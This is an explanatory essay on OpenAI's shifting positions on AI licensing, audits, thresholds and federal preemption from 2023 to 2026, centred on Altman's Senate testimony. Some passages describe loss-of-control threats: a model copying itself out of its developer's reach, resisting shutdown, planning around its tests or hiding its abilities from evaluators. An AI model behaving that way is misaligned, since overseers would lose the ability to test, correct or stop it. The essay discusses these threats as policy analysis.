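# AI executives' support for licensing and domestic regulation: OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

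## Licences, preemption and other terms of the debate

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, asked a US Senate committee to make companies like his obtain a licence for their most powerful models. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits, according to *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The following year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models. In 2025 it asked the federal government to relieve AI developers of state AI laws. By June 2026 it was calling for binding national rules, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In July its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, welcomed the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026). Whether these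 positions are consistent depends on exactly what OpenAI requested each time, because "regulation" can mean anything from a government veto over a product to a promise on a company's website.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory, with Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. It later took in outside investors through a commercial arm. Altman became chief executive in 2019, and in November 2022 the company released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made it widely known. OpenAI trains frontier models, the usual term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a law on frontier models in practice applies to OpenAI and a fairly small number of competitors.

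Altman proposed licensing partly as a safeguard against what specialists call loss of control, in which an AI system pursues ends its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. Such a system might copy itself to computers outside its developer's reach. Misuse is a separate danger, in which the system obeys a person who wants to cause harm, say by making a pathogen. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint lists both, alongside AI that speeds up its own development. Loss of control may be impossible to undo, in which case a lawsuit afterwards would be of little use. This strengthens the case for a check before release, provided that the check can detect the danger.

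### From licences to voluntary commitments

Governments have a fairly settled set of tools for regulating risky products. The table ranks them by how much a firm must do, or wait for, before it acts.

| Instrument | What it demands | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The firm may not carry on the activity until a public authority permits it, and the authority can withdraw the permission | A utility needs a licence to run a nuclear power plant |
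| Approval of each release | Every new product needs the authority's consent before it goes on sale | A drug company may not sell a new medicine until the regulator approves it |
| Mandatory tests and audits | The firm must test its product or let outsiders check its conduct | A listed company must have outside accountants audit its books |
| Transparency law | The firm must publish information about its product or its safety practices | A food maker must print the ingredients on the packet |
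| Registration | The firm must notify an authority but needs no permission | Owners of all but the lightest drones must register with the aviation authority |
| Liability after harm | Nothing in advance, but a court can order the firm to pay those it injures | Someone who falls from a defective ladder can sue its maker |
| Voluntary commitment | Whatever the firm has promised, for as long as it keeps the promise | Film studios submit their films for age ratings that no US law requires |

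Only licences and approvals let a public authority refuse permission. A nuclear operator holds a licence for an activity and keeps it as long as it follows the rules, while a drug maker needs a new approval for each product. AI developers update their models often, so having to seek approval for every version would slow them far more than a licence that covers a series of versions.

Mandatory testing can resemble licensing without giving the government power to block a release. In its 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Department of Commerce, evaluate the most capable models before public release. But the blueprint limits CAISI's role to evaluating models and recommending mitigations, "not to approve or block deployments", so a model could fail its evaluation and still be released. A developer could also release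 its model if CAISI missed a deadline. A draft Senate bill, reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), would give the government power to stop a release. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 is the least restrictive of the three. It set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators and, according to the Hoover Institution, expressly ruled out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing.

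How strict an audit is depends on the standard it uses. Accountants can audit a company's books because accounting rules exist, but frontier AI has no comparable body of rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore treats as a key open question which standards a statute should require audits to use, besides companies' own policies and existing regulations. If companies are audited mainly against their own policies, a company that promises little will pass easily.

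Transparency laws and registration require less of firms than licensing does and, on the face of it, less of the state. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) compares disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing for AI and finds difficulties with all of them. A disclosure rule may demand information that nobody can collect, and an agency without technical staff cannot verify what it receives. Registration criteria may not track risk. The paper's objections to licensing include the possibility that it entrenches the leading firms, a form of regulatory capture, in which a rule comes to serve the companies it should restrain.

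More broadly, they argue that a rule can be strict and still miss its target. If the fear is that chatbots would help amateurs build biological weapons, they argue, licensing chatbots might do less good than controlling laboratories or suppliers of raw materials. That argument rests partly on comparing a chatbot to Wikipedia, and this comparison is a poor guide to the models of 2026. The two questions they drew from the argument hold up better: whether compliance would materially reduce the harm at a feasible cost, and whether firms can comply at all.

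Liability appears low in the table because it requires nothing in advance. But it can cost a firm more than registration, and the prospect of a large award may change what the firm does before release. Legislators can also limit liability in exchange for other obligations, and some proposals would shield developers from lawsuits if they submit to audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a broad shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would give companies "something for nothing".

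Voluntary commitments bind a laboratory somewhat less than a signed contract does, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes how a laboratory could escape even a contract. If it faces a halt over a decision worth years of work, it can withdraw, restructure itself or move the work to another jurisdiction. The paper recommends contracts as a way to build expertise while legislators write the law, but concludes that durable oversight of the most powerful systems will need a statute with licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions.

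### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

Any of the binding instruments needs to define which models it covers. Without such a definition, a licensing law would apply even to a model a student trains for homework. Legislators have two main ways to write one.

A compute threshold is measured in the arithmetic operations used to train a model. One Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Ten thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that President Biden set in an executive order of October 2023. A developer whose model exceeded it had to notify the government, describe how it protected the model and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI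 Act has a lower threshold, 10²⁵, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

Heim and Koessler favour compute as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts and the company that rents out the computers can check it. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small firms without a special exemption. They concede that compute is a crude measure of danger, since a large model may be harmless and a small one hazardous, and that better training methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

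A fixed compute threshold also becomes too broad over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading systems doubles roughly every six months. At that pace, a threshold set at the compute of one year's largest model would be a sixty-fourth of the largest model's compute three years later, and a rule meant for a few very large developers would cover many ordinary ones. The paper also notes that existing regimes rely on figures that companies report themselves.

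More recent work has also weakened one of Heim and Koessler's main claims, that compute thresholds are hard to evade because less training generally means less ability. A model can make up for less training by using more compute on each answer, for example by reasoning longer or choosing among many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴, well below the European threshold, in a model that works this way. The figures are illustrative, but leading models now routinely reason at length before they answer, so the gap is real.

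The alternative is a capability threshold, which depends on what the model can do, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks unaided. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds in their internal safety policies, and tighten security and release controls when a model crosses one. These thresholds are closer to what people worry about but much harder to measure. Evaluators need a finished or nearly finished model, so a capability threshold cannot easily govern the decision to train one. Two competent teams may disagree about the result, and Stanford HAI observes that a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" has no self-evident meaning that a regulator could apply uniformly. *Who Can Say No?* adds a difficulty specific to AI, which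 is that the system being tested may be able to read the test and plan around it.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats capability as an imperfect proxy for risk. Even a perfect measurement of capability would not fully show how much harm a model could cause, because that also depends on who has access to it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler suggest using compute thresholds to identify the models that deserve a closer look, then capability tests to determine what their developers must do. This approach seems sensible, but it still requires choosing thresholds that are high enough to avoid burdening safe work and low enough to catch dangerous models.

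### Congress, the states and preemption

American states have a general power to make laws for the health, safety and welfare of their residents. Congress has only the powers listed in the Constitution, but its power over commerce between the states easily covers a product sold nationwide. Both can therefore regulate AI. When Congress has not acted, states may pass their own laws, though courts limit those that unduly burden interstate trade.

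Under federal preemption, which rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organisation, gives the example of a federal statute requiring airbags in all new cars, which would prevent New Hampshire from letting manufacturers leave them out. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for legislators, distinguishes express from implied preemption. Preemption is express when a statute specifies which state laws it displaces. It is implied when a court infers the displacement because a firm cannot obey both laws, because the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do, or because federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for the states, as in nuclear safety. A sufficiently complete federal licensing system for AI might therefore displace state safety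 rules even if the statute did not mention preemption.

Courts do not always find that federal law displaces state law. The Supreme Court has often presumed, though not consistently, that Congress does not intend to override the states' traditional powers. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it allowed state-law claims over a drug's label even though the federal government had regulated drug labels for more than a century.

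How much states can still regulate depends largely on how Congress words the statute. A federal rule can be a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which does not. Congress creates a ceiling when it forbids state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. The Supreme Court has read that wording to displace a state's extra requirements even where a company could comply with both the state and federal rules.

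An important question in the AI debate is whether preempted state rules would be replaced by a federal rule or by nothing. Federal law on medical devices bars states from adding to or varying its requirements, but the federal requirements remain. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 largely withdrew federal control of air fares and also barred states from regulating prices, routes and services, leaving these to competition. Lawyers sometimes call preemption without a federal replacement "null preemption". The rationale for air fares is that a passenger who dislikes the price can choose another airline. That rationale is weaker for catastrophic risks from AI, because the victims may never have been customers of an AI company.

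Preemption has been proposed for AI both with and without federal standards to replace state laws. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who favours preemption, wrote in *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) that Washington could set its own standards for frontier models "or simply prevent the states from doing so without any federal standards". The moratorium that Congress considered and dropped in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for a period, without setting federal standards. Thierer (2025), an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, told a House subcommittee that September that Congress could revive the moratorium, or else displace particular state laws and put CAISI in charge of frontier model safety. He argued that without preemption one or two large states would in effect write the rules for the whole country.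 Opponents of preemption generally answer that state laws allow experiment, are closer to voters and give injured people a route to compensation.

Many proposals fall in between, with a federal rule narrower than the state laws it would displace. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The advocacy group Public Knowledge objected that it would bar even light-touch state transparency rules. The sponsors rewrote the bill and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. The new version would preempt state law only on the catastrophic risks that the federal framework addresses, according to Capitol Releases, and Public Knowledge endorsed it. Readers can assess any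 such bill by checking which state duties it would end and which federal duties, if any, would cover the same risks.

The president cannot override state AI laws simply by ordering it, and a federal agency's regulation can override them only within powers that Congress has given the agency. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that has contested each federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, November 2026). Preemption therefore depends on Congress, where committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

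## What Sam Altman asked Congress for in May 2023

Altman first called for governments to regulate AI in 2015, nine months before OpenAI's launch. He was then president of Y Combinator, which funds early-stage start-ups. VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator's Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation* reported that he generally thought governments regulated technology too much. He made an exception for what he called superhuman machine intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people in many respects and can improve itself.

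Altman set out his reasons in two blog posts. *Machine intelligence, part 1* called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *Machine intelligence, part 2*, published in the first week of March 2015 according to Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015), proposed that all governments regulate the technology, though he thought it was probably still decades away. He thought the United States would need a new agency to do this because the federal government had lost the technology industry's trust. Regulators would look for groups training powerful systems, and companies would periodically show them what their systems could do, without having to explain how they worked. Beyond a certain checkpoint, the law could restrict development to computers with no network connection,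 require a person to approve each step of self-improvement, and have outside reviewers examine parts of the software. Altman doubted that these safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors, but thought them worth trying. He expected companies to comply mostly because their investors would not want to break major laws.

Altman's 2015 blog post on regulating machine intelligence already included a new agency, a threshold for stricter rules, and checks by outsiders, all of which were part of his 2023 proposal. He proposed then that companies report their progress, but not that they need a licence to proceed. He also hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys" while holding back innovation as little as possible.

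By May 2015 Altman was planning to build AI himself. On 25 May he wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a non-profit, with start-up-like pay for the researchers, and added that they would obviously "comply with/aggressively support all regulation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints the email from court files.

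A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. One of its five points was to publish a "regulation letter" once the laboratory was under way, with a message that starting the project had made Altman think about the constraints the world needed. He offered to leave Musk's name off and expected more people to support the letter after its release. Musk replied that he agreed with everything. In his later lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk said that Altman had approached him in early March 2015 to help draft an open letter urging the US government to regulate AI. He alleged in the complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Elon Musk alleges OpenAI was a bait and switch scheme*, that this began a scheme to win his money by feigning concern. This is Musk's interpretation, and the blog posts fit it only loosely, since Altman addressed them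 to the public.

The 2015 documents are good evidence that Altman supported regulation before he had a market lead to defend. They are weaker evidence about licensing. A promise to support all regulation committed him to little when hardly any AI regulation existed, and in the June email he was timing a public appeal for rules around the launch of his own laboratory.

### The licence, the tests and the audits

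On 16 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, Altman testified under oath before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for his criticism of current AI. Several senators regretted that Congress had not regulated social media. Dick Durbin, the full committee's chair, said he could not recall large companies coming before it to plead for regulation.

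Altman's request grew firmer during the morning. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he said that the government "should consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities". Because he offered registration as an alternative to licensing, Congress could have followed this advice without giving anyone the power to refuse a model. When he summarised the statement aloud, he replaced registration with testing, but softened "should consider" to "might consider".

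Both versions covered developing models as well as releasing them, so a company might have needed permission before it started training. Altman also wanted companies to test their models internally and externally before release and to publish the results. Experts and organisations would write the safety standards together and update them as the technology changed. He did not say how much influence the companies would have in that process.

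Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, noted that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether Altman's tools should need a licence too. Altman said yes, and that OpenAI had been calling for this. He agreed that an agency should do the licensing. Graham then suggested that the agency should be able to take a licence away, which could put a company out of business, and Altman replied that this should clearly be among its powers. When Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, later also compared AI systems to nuclear reactors, Altman called it "a great analogy".

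Altman made his most specific proposals in reply to Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, who asked each witness for two or three reforms. Altman said he would form a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could withdraw licences and would enforce safety standards. The standards would focus on tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before deployment. Independent experts would audit whether the model met the standards, including its percentage scores on particular questions.

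Altman gave the example of testing whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. OpenAI had arranged a preliminary evaluation of this kind before it released GPT-4, its leading model at the time. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, assessed the model's ability to carry out certain autonomous actions.

Altman's reply to Kennedy went well beyond his written statement. If a model must pass a test before release, someone can block the release, which is close to requiring approval of each new model. Altman did not say who would set the passing standard. He was also not negotiating over a bill. Kennedy had invited each witness to imagine having absolute power, which makes it easy to propose bold measures. Still, nobody had pushed Altman towards mandatory tests, and he could have kept to the vaguer wording of his written statement.

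Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman answered that he loved his current job and offered to recommend qualified people. He also said that he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid enough for health insurance. If that was true, he did not stand to gain from a rise in the value of OpenAI shares, but he could still have had other reasons, including financial ones, to want the company to succeed.

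### Which models would need a licence

Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, could not picture a licensing scheme for something as vast as AI. She had raised the example of a widely shared fake image of Donald Trump's arrest. Altman said that requiring labels on generated images would be a good policy. She replied that this needed no licensing scheme, and he agreed. He explained that the licence was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than for what models could do at the time. AGI is usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He said reaching it might take a long time, but he was not sure how long.

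This answer changes the meaning of his reply to Graham, who had asked about "these tools you're creating". OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 without a licence, and would have needed one only as its models approached the threshold. One can defend this as sensible targeting, since the dangers Altman had in mind, such as a model escaping its developer's control, belonged mainly to future systems. It also meant that his licensing proposal, the strictest rule suggested that morning, would at first have placed no burden on his own company.

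Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked how a law should define what it covered. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, but regulators would have to adjust it as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a capability threshold because it would be more accurate, though harder to write. Pressed for examples, he named models that could help create novel biological agents and models that could persuade or manipulate people. He said the law should limit both what a deployed model can do and what it actually does.

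A persuasion threshold is hard to reconcile with what he had told Hirono. Earlier in the hearing he had said that the models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the following year. Marcus had also cited a study, not yet published, which found that language models with built-in opinions changed their users' views. On that evidence, the threshold might have covered products already on the market. A great deal therefore depended on a definition that Altman said he was giving off the cuff.

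Marcus wanted a safety review, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's, before any company released a new system to about 100 million people. The developer would have to argue that the benefits outweighed the harms, and outside scientists would check the argument. He also wanted an agency that could recall products after release. The review would plausibly have applied to ChatGPT's next major version, whether or not it was close to AGI.

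In the same month, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, in which Altman and his co-founders Brockman and Sutskever discussed controls on systems far more capable than those of 2023. The blog Jabberwocking quoted a passage saying that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below a "significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". The blogger put superintelligence about twenty years off and dismissed the offer as "pie in the sky". His forecast was only a guess, but his complaint about the threshold is stronger, because a company gives up little by supporting a licence while nobody has built a system that needs one.

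### Smaller developers and the six-month pause

Altman asked Congress to regulate smaller AI projects more lightly. He told Ossoff that a new law should not stop smaller companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale, and that models below the threshold should come under a different framework. When Welch asked about the dangers of creating an agency, Altman said the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, because a burden that OpenAI could handle might crush a smaller firm. He still wanted small developers to follow some rules, since a small model can also cause great harm.

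Altman also warned Welch that an agency might slow American industry until China or someone else moved ahead. In 2015 he had dismissed this concern, writing that a little regulation was unlikely to outweigh US companies' head start and talent.

Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about the concentration of power in a few companies. Altman expected that only a small number of firms would have the resources to train leading models. He saw danger in that but also an advantage, since the public would have fewer companies to watch. He thought wide access was the answer to concentration, because thousands of businesses could build products on OpenAI's models. Booker was sceptical, since he had heard similar promises about earlier technologies and a business that builds on OpenAI's models still depends on OpenAI.

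Altman rejected a pause in training. In March 2023 an open letter, whose signatories included Marcus and Musk, had called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. When Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked Altman whether he would pause, Altman said that the letter framed the issue wrongly and that nobody had explained what would happen when the six months ended. He argued that what mattered was audits, "red teaming" (in which testers try to make a model misbehave) and safety standards that a model must pass before training. He expected that developers would sometimes have to stop because they had found something they did not understand, but he saw no reason yet to hold off training the next model.

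His objection to a pause was consistent with support for licensing, which would let development continue under conditions. He told Hawley that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to begin within six months, so a pause of that length would hardly have changed its schedule. *Governance of superintelligence*, which Altman wrote with colleagues, argued more broadly that stopping the technology would take something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then. Nobody at the hearing pushed hard for the pause. Booker thought it unenforceable, and Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat in the chair, feared that foreign rivals would carry on. Marcus said that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally", and that he cared more about delaying mass deployment until developers had shown their systems to be safe.

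### IBM, Marcus and the right to sue

IBM disagreed with Altman about what the law should regulate. Montgomery asked Congress for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Congress would define the high-risk uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would tell people when they were dealing with a machine, and for risky uses they would have to assess and disclose how their systems performed, including on tests for bias. She said the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, was consistent with this approach.

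When Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, Christina Montgomery of IBM said she did not think so, because existing regulators already covered many of the problems. She allowed that some tools might need a licence. Later, when Booker asked whether she could envision the need for a specialised agency, she said she absolutely could.

IBM's approach had the advantage of addressing uses that were already causing concern, such as automated hiring, lending and election material, without waiting for AGI. Hirono identified its weakness. The same general-purpose model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a regulator who looks only at uses may have trouble deciding what the model's developer owes. Rules about uses also don't address a model that is dangerous before anyone uses it, which Altman's test for self-copying was meant to catch. Montgomery's position also suited IBM's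 business. By her description, IBM sells to other companies and has no consumer platform, so it had little to gain from a regime aimed at the makers of the most powerful chatbots.

Marcus backed a licence and a new agency, but added regulatory capture to Welch's list of dangers. He warned that government might appear to act while nothing really changed, and that the rules might be so burdensome that only big companies could comply, shutting out small ones. He had also criticized the industry's usual plan as relying on trust it had not earned. He said that missions drift, and that OpenAI, founded to work free of financial pressure, was now largely beholden to Microsoft. Altman addressed this concern in his written statement, saying that OpenAI's non-profit parent controlled the business, that profits were capped, and that Microsoft had no board seat despite investing billions.

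Altman had urged the senators to spend more time on the risks of future, more capable systems. Near the end of the hearing, Marcus said for the record that from the next chair Altman's "sincerity in talking about those fears" was physically apparent in a way that television did not convey. The remark is some evidence that the fears were real, since Marcus is one of the industry's sharper critics, but a person can sincerely fear a technology and still prefer the remedy that suits his company. Marcus added that whatever Altman's values, other people could buy such companies and do what they liked with them.

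Altman had been slow to name those fears. Blumenthal had read out the line from the 2015 post about the threat to humanity's existence, suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs and described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". After Marcus pointed out that he had not answered, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. In the 2015 post, he had compared superhuman machines to aliens. He may have discussed GPT-4 separately from such machines because it was nowhere near superhuman, but the senators would have heard much less about extinction than readers of the blog.

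Hawley doubted that an agency would help. He said that for a century regulators had usually ended up controlled by the interests they supervised. He proposed that Congress instead create a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue, alone or in a class action. Altman seemed puzzled and asked whether people couldn't already sue OpenAI. Hawley replied that no federal law guaranteed them a hearing. Altman then said that clearer laws on the technology and consumer protection would definitely be a good thing, without saying whether he supported the new right. He had earlier told Graham that OpenAI did not claim the protection of Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

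Marcus thought lawsuits were too slow, since they can last a decade, and poorly suited to harms such as mass misinformation that existing law hardly covers. Montgomery was more comfortable with them, having long supported a duty of reasonable care. Hawley's plan would have needed no threshold, so it would have applied to ChatGPT as soon as Congress passed it, whereas Altman's licence would have covered only more powerful systems.

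### The written answers of June 2023

OpenAI answered the senators' follow-up questions on 22 June, five weeks after the hearing, in Altman's *Questions for the Record* (2023). The company supported the development of "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models". A foundation model, such as GPT-4, is one that developers can adapt to many tasks. The proposal covered models likely to prove more capable than those "previously shown to be safe", which suggests that the requirements would start before AGI. They would not apply to the models OpenAI was already selling.

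In his written answers, Altman compared the licence to those in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. He wrote that licensees "could be required" to assess risks before deployment and to adopt the best available security and safeguards. He described how to define the covered models and how to spare smaller firms unnecessary burdens as "open questions". He gave Kennedy and Durbin the same passage word for word. He did not mention the new agency, the power to revoke licences or the independent audits that he had proposed in person.

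Kennedy had asked for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before release, which Altman had promised at the hearing. OpenAI instead described its own procedures and referred him to the GPT-4 System Card, its published account of that model's risks and safeguards. It said that an internal safety board gave extra review to models likely to be much more capable than their predecessors, but not to models comparable to those already on sale. Sometimes the company set a numerical target, such as a percentage of refusals in a category of risky requests. At other times it judged whether its understanding of the risks had settled enough to make release safe.

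Some of this vagueness was fair, because there were no agreed tests for dangerous capabilities in 2023, and the company described them as an active area of research. But a licensing agency cannot enforce a judgement that a company's understanding has settled. It needs a standard that outsiders can apply. Altman had also offered to send Ossoff a considered list of capabilities for the threshold. The official record includes his answers to four senators, not including Ossoff.

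The company went into more detail on liability. It wanted AI developers, the businesses that build on their models, and users to share responsibility according to what each controls. Courts would consider whether a developer had stated which uses it forbade and built reasonable safeguards, and whether a user had evaded them. It said that overly strict rules might lead developers to censor their models, while lax ones would let companies profit at society's expense. This approach would mostly give careful developers a defence, and it did not endorse Hawley's call to let people harmed by AI sue the companies.

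Altman did not ask Congress to override state law, either at the hearing or in writing. OpenAI first made that request in 2025. Marcus, not Altman, complained about a patchwork of state rules. He worried that companies might have to train separate models for Missouri and California if the two states had different rules.

### The five elements of the 2023 proposal

The proposal is firmest in Altman's spoken replies and loosest in the company's written texts. He also wanted international standards, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, but what he asked of Congress for the United States comes down to five elements:

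- A new federal agency would license the development and release of models above a threshold, which Altman preferred to define by capability.
- The agency could revoke a licence.
- A model would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment.
- Independent experts would audit whether models met the safety standards.
- Start-ups, open-source projects and researchers working below the threshold would face lighter rules.

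## How a licence for AI models would have worked, and why Congress passed none

In the summer of 2023, Altman's five elements lacked the detail a senator would have needed to draft a bill. Altman had not said where the threshold would be, what the tests would measure or who would set the passing score. OpenAI supplied a little of this detail in two other texts, and a group of researchers that included some of its staff supplied much more that July.

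The first text was a post on superintelligence that OpenAI published six days after the hearing. In it, Altman and two other founders mainly wanted an international authority, which they expected to reach in stages. Companies would first adopt some of its likely requirements voluntarily. Individual countries could then implement them by inspecting the most powerful systems, ordering audits, testing compliance with safety standards and restricting release. The founders wanted to spare existing products because they judged the risks of 2023's models comparable to those of other internet technologies. They feared that regulating these models like far more powerful systems would draw attention away from the latter.

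The second text, OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), dated 12 June, answered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that had asked in April how to hold AI developers accountable. Its passage on licensing closely resembles the written answers that Altman sent the senators ten days later. It suggested that developers might have to register training runs that they expected to produce highly capable models, so that officials would know about them in advance. The government might also license the firms that supply computing power. That would give a regulator a second point of control, since a data-centre operator could turn away an unlicensed customer.

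In its comment, OpenAI was as tentative about the licence as Altman had been in his written answers. It was more definite that voluntary commitments on matters such as pre-deployment testing had a role in the interim. The White House announced such commitments less than six weeks later.

### Standards, visibility and enforcement

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes in much more detail what a licensing regime might contain. Four of its 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and others worked at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks. The paper cautions that authorship does not commit anyone, or anyone's employer, to every claim, so it would be wrong to read it as company policy. Still, the paper and OpenAI's comment to the NTIA list the same four licensed industries in the same order, from air travel to banking, so the two probably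 share some drafting.

The authors argued that frontier models are hard to regulate in the usual way, by policing how people use a product. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in training, and developers may not notice them. Once a model is on the market, nobody can reliably prevent misuse. Models can also spread beyond their developer's control. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMa model on application in February 2023, and within a week users had posted its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, on several websites. Thieves could also steal a model before its release. Rules that begin at the point of sale would therefore come too late for some of the danger.

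The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" proposed three building blocks. First, governments would sponsor a process for writing safety standards, involving AI researchers, ethicists, academics and consumer representatives. Second, disclosure duties, audits and whistleblower protection would let regulators see what developers were doing. Third, the standards would be enforced, with options ranging from voluntary certification to a supervisor with power to fine and, at the strictest, a licence. A licence would let the government stop an activity before it began, rather than punish a breach afterwards.

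Anderljung and colleagues thought it was too early for licences. They saw no sign that any general-purpose model yet had abilities dangerous enough to justify one, and thought that licensing the models of 2023 might impose a burden out of proportion to the risk. In their view, governments could start on standards and visibility at once, and turn to licensing if the evidence pointed to large-scale harm and weaker measures looked inadequate. Altman's position was similar, except that he had asked Congress to create the agency straight away.

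The paper acknowledged several risks. Strict rules might drive companies to other countries, though the paper argued that a government could limit this by regulating which models its residents may use, wherever the developer is based. If training became cheap enough for millions of people, controlling a few developers would no longer work. An agency without expert staff would depend on the industry for information and might fall under its influence. Officials could abuse the power to stop AI models for narrow political ends. Licensing could also concentrate power in the companies that held licences, which became the main criticism of Altman's proposal.

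### One model, from notice to revocation

Suppose Congress had passed a licensing law and a company planned to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The computing alone would have cost about $300 million, based on the price estimates in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

The company would first give notice. Because the model would not yet exist, officials would have to decide from the company's plans whether the law covered it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a possible threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which would cover this model. They also discussed a rule close to OpenAI's, covering any model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. That rule would adjust as regulators cleared more models, but nobody could reliably predict a model's relative capability before training, since a better algorithm can outweigh a difference in compute. The group did not settle on a definition,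 and some of them wanted it to cover any attempt to advance general abilities, whether or not the model was likely to be dangerous.

It was also unsettled whether a company would need permission to train a model or would only have to give notice. OpenAI's comment referred to a licence "to create" a model. The researchers were more confident about a licence for wide release, and called one for development a possible complement. They argued for a development licence because unreleased models can be stolen, and because developers use models internally long before customers see them, or never sell them. The drawback is that requiring permission to train burdens research, including safety research. Few industries need approval at this stage, though the researchers pointed to experimental aircraft and to laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. They suggested that a training licence require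 protection against theft and a risk assessment before each training run.

Developers commonly save copies of a model during training, and the company would test some of these before the final version. One set of tests would look for dangerous abilities, such as designing a biochemical weapon. Another would check controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. A model might conceal its abilities from testers, and the authors thought controllability might be harder to assess than dangerous abilities.

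Nobody had set the pass mark, and Anderljung and colleagues showed why it would be hard to choose. They argued that a model's ability counts as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk compared with what people could do without it. A high score on a biology quiz would prove little, so testers would have to compare people working with and without the model. Evaluation methods in 2023 also relied heavily on each evaluator's judgement, so a company denied a licence on that evidence would have had good grounds to complain.

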